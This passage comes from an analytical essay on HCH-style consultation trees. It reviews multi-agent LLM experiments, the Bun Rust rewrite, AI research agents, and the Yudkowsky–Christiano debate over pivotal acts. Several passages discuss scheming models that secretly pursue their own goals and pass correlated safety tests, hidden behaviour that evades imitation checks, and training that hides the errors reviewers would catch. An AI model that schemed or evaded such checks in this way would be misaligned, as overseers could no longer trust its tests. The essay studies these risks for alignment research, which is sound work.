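| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, none of the systems produces much useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single model has the highest average. The team with parallel subtasks stays behind, but the gap shrinks from 4.9 points at 1,000 tokens to 2.7 at 10,000. That is roughly what we would see if dividing the work lowered scores and more tokens could gradually make up the loss.

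All the curves nearly flatten out, with the single model and the debaters at almost the same level. In the test Christiano suggested, this would mean the node's own ability is the limit. But the models didn't have to use their whole allowance, so the last rows may involve little more thinking than the ones before. The questions also depend on knowledge of the world, and no arrangement of copies can supply a fact that none of them knows or can look up.

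The two approaches succeeded on different questions, which the averages don't show. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, the single model and the pipeline were both right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single model on 124, and only the pipeline on 72. Choosing the right answer whenever either approach gave it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single model. The pipeline tended to consider about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to a right answer the single model had missed and sometimes to a wrong one. In 23 cases, it found the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer.

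Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that the models had to read. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still did better, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly ahead. The single model also did better when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. So splitting up the work can help when the text is so corrupted that one reader can no longer separate good information from bad.

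Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's, and found 123 cases in which a group of communicating models beat a single attempt and could also be compared with a vote among independent attempts. In 53 of them, the group did no better than the vote. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of such groups, so these figures don't show how often groups help in general.

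### Where a team helps and where it hurts

Questions with short factual answers may be a poor test of teamwork. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks, in which a model has to look things up, use software and react to what happens. They tested 260 configurations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now less capable than the leading systems. In one of their four team designs, a coordinator assigns work to the other agents and combines the results, like a tree with a single level below the root.

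| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, with little need to communicate until the end. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks in a grid, and crafting the wall. One team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third make the wall. Dividing the task this way saved no work and gave the agents messages to write and read.

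Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but by their own figures, teams took 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which enforces a token limit on each team run, notes that Kim and colleagues matched average reasoning tokens and maximum numbers of steps but did not describe such a limit. The losses in Minecraft are therefore hard to attribute to a lack of computation, while the gains in finance may partly come from teams doing more work.

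They also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but the statistical term behind it was only suggestive after they corrected for the number of tests. Even if the rule holds, it may describe tasks that left little room for improvement, so it doesn't imply that a tree of better nodes would fail at harder tasks.

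The researchers tested two Gemini models with one to nine agents. The weaker model did best with seven. The stronger one peaked with fewer agents when they all talked to each other, and gained little beyond five when they worked under a coordinator. Over all designs, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and an extrapolation to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token use for web development, with the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents.

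We can't take these peaks as the limit for a consultation tree, because a tree needs far fewer connections. A group of 1,000 agents who all talk to each other has 499,500 pairs, while a tree of 1,000 nodes has 999 links, and each node communicates only with its parent and its own helpers. A tree could therefore grow much larger before communication overwhelmed it, as long as the short messages contained what their readers needed.

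On the web-research task, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. This is a little surprising if splitting up a problem is the hard part, but a web search is fairly easy to split up. The result might be different for the mathematics puzzles on which GPT-5.2 needed hints.

### When each copy holds part of the evidence

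In Tran and Kiela's experiments, one worker could usually have done the task alone. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a case in which no copy of the model had enough information by itself. Five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, had to choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them.

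A single call that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five copies with partial views used about 23,600 tokens to debate and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than chance. When the experimenter replaced the copies' messages with ones from unrelated questions, they did slightly better, at 24.8%.

The debaters failed because they didn't tell each other what they knew. All five copies mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most copies first favoured the wrong candidate, and when the other four agreed with a copy, it changed its mind only 4% of the time. Agreement in such a group is a poor sign of correctness. In a separate test, where every copy saw the same exam questions, debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered independently.

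A consultation tree might avoid this because the root can ask each helper to list every criterion on its page, and all ten would fit easily into the root's context. The root must know to ask for them, which would be easy here because the experimenter had already divided the evidence into labelled criteria. In a film review or a research project, a helper may not recognize that a detail matters, and the root can't ask about it without knowing it exists.

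### Mathematics and half a million lines of code

Larger systems have produced more impressive work, but with few controls to identify what caused it. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) runs several lines of mathematical research in parallel. Some of its agents criticize the work of others, and built-in rules stop the system from taking shortcuts when a problem proves intractable. Practising mathematicians steer the research, so they supply some of the judgement that HCH's own nodes would have to provide. The paper also gives benchmark scores for the whole system, but we can't tell from them how much worse one of its agents would have done alone with the same budget.

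Software provides an even larger example. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, and until 2026 its code was mostly in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Sumner discloses that he has an interest in the story, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 did much of the work.

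The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team of engineers a full year. Sumner first promised an account of the rewrite on 9 May and published it on 8 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about such tools, remarks that the rewrite itself took less time than that, so it took under two months. Sumner also claims that recent versions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code run on the Rust version. Willison found in his own copy a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim.

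This is far more than a single consultation could do, but the task was exceptionally easy to divide. The old program was already split into files and functions, and it specified what each part of the new one should do. A test suite could check the pieces, so nobody had to rely on an agent's assessment of its own work. Sumner also spent three hours discussing the plan with Claude before any coding began, made trial runs, and had agents review each other's code. A team asked only to "build a faster JavaScript tool" would first have had to work out a design, which Sumner's agents could get from the existing code.

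### How present systems differ from HCH

These agents are very different from copies of Hugh. The safety case for HCH depends on Hugh having good intentions and understanding his own small task, whereas developers train current agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The agents may learn methods that work for reasons nobody knows, so every node in a tree of them can contain opaque optimization.

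A modern agent may also work for hours. It can read many files, run a program, see it fail and try again, all within what we would count as a single node. This removes much of the difficulty of short consultations. A programmer in Ought's relay had ten minutes to understand the notes and fix the code, whereas one of Sumner's agents could keep going until the tests passed. The longer each node works, the less we learn about whether the job could have been divided into short pieces.

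Shared files have a similar effect, because agents can look up what others have done and leave work for others to continue. A system with shared files resembles strong HCH or an ordinary company more than plain HCH. The recursive models of Yang and colleagues are closer to plain HCH because each call sees only its own text, but they were trained on records of a known algorithm.

The results are still harder to interpret when the nodes already exceed people at some tasks. Claude knew both Zig and Rust before the project started, while the people in Yudkowsky's example start with arithmetic and have to discover everything else. If a tree of expert nodes produces expert work, the quality may come mostly from the nodes' existing skill. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is useful here because it compares greater depths with depth 0, where the root has the same text and programming tools but no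 other nodes to consult.

The differences also weaken the negative results. When a small model leaves out its evidence, we learn little about how careful people who have practised using a consultation tree would do, and designers could instruct the model to report everything. To test HCH itself, researchers would have to limit each node to a short task, keep it from reading other nodes' files, and probably use a model trained to imitate people. Such a system would do worse at most practical jobs, so companies have little reason to build one.

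### What makes a task divisible

Difficulty doesn't explain which tasks divide well. Kim and colleagues found that teams improved results on financial analysis but made them much worse on Minecraft crafting, though the two tasks score 0.41 and 0.42 on their complexity scale of 0 to 1. They think the difference arises because each step in Minecraft depends on the one before.

However, the million-move run of the Towers of Hanoi was just as sequential, and it succeeded even though each call was given little more than the position of the disks and the previous move. This suggests that a chain of steps can be divided among calls if little information has to pass from one step to the next. The Minecraft tasks were also so short that there was hardly any work to hand over, and a longer project in the same game might have favoured the team.

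In the successful divisions, little information had to pass between the agents. On OOLONG, a helper needs one line of text and returns a category. In the financial tasks, an agent can read a long filing and report a few figures. When the Bun agents translated a function, the old code specified most of what they needed to know. In the test with five partial views, the messages could also have been short, but the copies didn't know which of their clues would matter to the others. A group can therefore fail at a task that is divisible in principle if it divides the task badly.

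With some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5 could find a workable way to divide the OOLONG texts, but GPT-5.2 often couldn't find one for mathematics. None of these experiments tested whether a tree could invent something like Hessian-free optimization from much simpler ideas. Testing this would require problems whose solutions are easy to check but which nobody has yet explained how to divide, and a single node with the same total budget for comparison.

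## Whether a tree could carry out a world-altering task

Sumner estimates that the agents that translated Bun did work that would have taken a small team a year. A world-altering task would have to end the danger from advanced AI, or at least greatly reduce it. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what that would involve, so they also disagree about how capable a tree would need to be.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

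At the end of his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in capability amplification. A real tree would consist of models that imitate people imperfectly, and later of models that imperfectly imitate whole trees. He would have to believe that:

- Developers can train such models before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
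- The imitations keep the good character of the people they imitate, despite their imperfections.
- Together, they are powerful enough for a pivotal act, and the good intentions of the members still govern what the whole tree does. Both must remain true when a new model imitates the tree.
- Developers can trust the imitators. Either they have one powerful AI that they trust to imitate people faithfully, or they can get reliable imitation from many AIs that they don't trust.

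The condition about power and intentions matters most for how capable the tree can become. A tree might be powerful enough if it runs a program nobody understands, but Yudkowsky also wants it to be safe, as it might be if it did only what its members understand. His challenge about Hessian-free optimization expresses his doubt that one tree can be both.

Whether the imitations stay good depends on how they differ from the original person. Yudkowsky thought a model that behaved exactly like Christiano, only five IQ points duller, would probably be safe. He saw no such guarantee in a model that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano, because it could differ in any way they didn't notice. He compared this to a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but checking that it does nothing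 else is much harder. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the model's reasoning could detect such hidden behavior.

Yudkowsky would accept a method that made the system about 20 times slower, but not a million times slower. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", which fits his goal of building AI that can compete with other systems at everyday work. These figures are for the trained system, since nobody would run the whole tree.

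### The claim that no weak act is enough

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky explained why he thinks a pivotal act takes so much power. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well, so he thinks the leader has to use its own system to stop them. His rough example of the power needed is nanomachines that destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed.

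He then claims that "there are no pivotal weak acts". Such an act would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI a year later, but would require so little capability that the system performing it would be safe because it is weak. He argues that if people could solve the problem with their current abilities, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. His standard for safety is low, since he would accept a system that performed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

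The argument doesn't rule out a tree, because a tree can be far more powerful than its members. Each consultation might be something a person could safely do today, but together they could add up to three million years of thinking, which no present organization can do. The argument does mean that a tree able to stop every other developer can't be safe merely because it is weak. Its designers would have to show that the members' good intentions carry over to the whole tree, which is again Yudkowsky's main condition.

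### Keeping up with rivals

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI could have used to grow. None of these has to be decisive. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cares more about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, while MIRI is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

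In an online discussion, Christiano said he wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI could. He also wanted it to help with alignment research, policy and law enforcement. He described a good outcome as "like humans but faster".

On this view, a tree only has to reason well enough to oversee a system slightly weaker than itself, because iterated amplification proceeds in small steps. Christiano argued in 2017 that developers can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone tries to build one with an IQ of 200.

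Someone guessing at Yudkowsky's reply raised two problems. Even the learning system needed for the first step might be powerful enough to be dangerous, and a developer who trained the IQ-200 system directly would probably reach that level first. Christiano answered that the first step needed only an AI similar to those that already existed. His answer has held up fairly well for that step, since experiments with recursive calls show that language models can now take part in such trees. But it doesn't address the developer who skips the intermediate steps.

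Christiano's standard requires the tree to complete every task in a long series of modest ones, rather than a single enormous task, until people no longer depend on it. The tree still fails if its maximum capability is lower than that of its rivals.

Others doubted that keeping up would be enough. One commenter argued that if attack is easier than defence, even aligned systems as powerful as the unaligned ones can't protect everyone unless someone takes drastic action. Another worried that a single system might gain power so quickly that having matched it beforehand wouldn't help. Christiano expected the balance between attack and defence to shift gradually, which would give states time to respond with protective technology, laws and treaties. A third commenter pointed out that if slightly weaker AI systems have already taken the easy opportunities, even a pivotal act requires a competitive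 system.

How competent a tree must be depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. If one developer quickly gets far ahead, a single great feat may be possible and necessary. If many developers advance together, the tree has to be efficient at many kinds of work, and a highly capable but slow tree would be of little use.

### A new technology or alignment research

Yudkowsky's usual example of a powerful act involves nanotechnology. He argues that a million failed attempts to build it would be too expensive, so an AI would have to train on cheaper tasks and then apply what it learned to a very different task. Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that early powerful systems will probably train on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. Such a project resembles a consultation tree, although its members could remember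 their earlier work.

Christiano would rather have AI do alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" research tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe involves many such tasks.

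| What the task requires | A radically new technology | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | Probably many, in physics, chemistry and engineering | Probably some, such as a usable account of what a network knows |
| Experiments in the world | Laboratory work, which the tree has to wait for | Mostly on computers, though some failures may appear only after days of activity |
| Checkable intermediate results | Measurements of each part | Proofs and code, but not whether a test of honesty really measures honesty |
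| A check on the final result | The device works or it doesn't | No safe test of a powerful system that might be misaligned |

Christiano thinks people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a result than to produce it. This is convincing for a device, which someone can test by switching it on, but less so for alignment, where a mistake may become visible only after developers have deployed the system. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook.

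They also describe a problem with combining results that is especially serious for a tree. Suppose we think a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten researchers each test it. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every time. After ten passes, the chance that it is scheming is still about 9%.

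Ten helpers in a tree might each examine one test and correctly report a pass, yet the root would then be about 90 times too confident. The root could assign further nodes to compare the tests two at a time, which takes only 45 consultations. But Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can be dependent even when every pair is independent. They conclude that existing methods, including iterated amplification and debate, don't handle such evidence satisfactorily. Dividing the work would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

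A new technology would therefore probably demand more invention from the tree, and alignment research more judgement.

### Twenty million consultations

The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes giving the remaining alignment problems to trustworthy AI systems about as capable as people, because developers could run them at extremely high speeds and volumes. We can make a rough estimate of the volume. If 1,000 researchers work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, they work

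1,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 20,000,000 hours

or 20 million one-hour consultations. If each node asks ten sub-questions, a tree with nine levels has room for 111 million.

Cost would not be an obstacle. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that one of their research agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 20 million hours would cost about $80 million with agents and $3 billion with people.

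The time needed depends on how many questions have to wait for earlier answers. If every node can ask all its questions at once, a tree with nine levels takes nine hours. If every node above the bottom needs a second round of questions based on the replies to the first, the tree takes 511 hours, or about three weeks. With three rounds, it takes more than 13 months. AI models may work much faster than people, but the time would still grow in the same proportions.

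The sum assumes a good deal:

- An hour in a fresh consultation is worth an hour of a researcher's career. If each node spends 50 minutes reading notes, the tree needs 120 million consultations.
- Dividing the work multiplies the effort by a fixed amount. Ought's relay players spent 8 to 36 times as long per solved puzzle as the organizers thought one person would need. A slowdown of 36 would raise the total to 720 million consultations, which fit into a tenth level. This fails if the slowdown grows with difficulty or if nobody can divide some large subproblem.
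- Copies can replace a thousand researchers with different training, even though the copies share their blind spots.
- Thinking is what takes the time. Ten years of research also include waiting for experiments, which extra consultations can't speed up.
- The tree can recognize which of its results are right and which lines of work to abandon.
- Ten thousand researcher-years would be enough. Christiano himself says that society has put so little effort into alignment that we mostly don't know how hard it is.

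Increasing the total amount of consultation tenfold adds only one level to the tree, but extra levels don't help if disconnected hours of work can't be combined into a long project.

### AI agents as researchers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 provide the closest evidence on whether AI agents can do such research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for computing. It could search the web and delegate work to subagents. Researchers who wrote the original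 papers then reviewed the results.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging the computers and running hundreds of experiments. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up on them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned to explore for at least 36 hours and stopped after five.

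AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the experts later pointed out, which lends some support to Christiano's view of checking. However, both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether these reviewers would have recognized a good one. Their criticism also did little to improve the papers, because the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues think more time would only have produced longer papers with the same central faults. If so, another million hours from similar agents might add very little to the consultation sum.

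A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the core team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

Chen and colleagues' agents did much better on narrower problems. They had to find training methods that reduce ten known failures in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user's opinions. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, received scores on public benchmarks, and tried again. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

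Experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of these failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

They also tried something close to Christiano's chain of small steps. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit for the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system was improving a stronger one, which is harder than what Christiano asks of a tree. But the agent got feedback on its progress from the audit, which covered only failures that people already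 knew how to describe.

Neither study tested a tree of short consultations or compared groups of different sizes with a single agent on the same total budget. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent directed each project for days, with access to all its files. It gradually lost track of its instructions, a problem that short consultations might avoid. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents started a fresh session for every attempt and relied on a memory file, so they were somewhat closer to Ought's relay. But each session ran from choosing an idea to training the model, and each agent could read what the others had tried. In a test on flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with this shared record and 17.1% without it, though the researchers ran each version only once.
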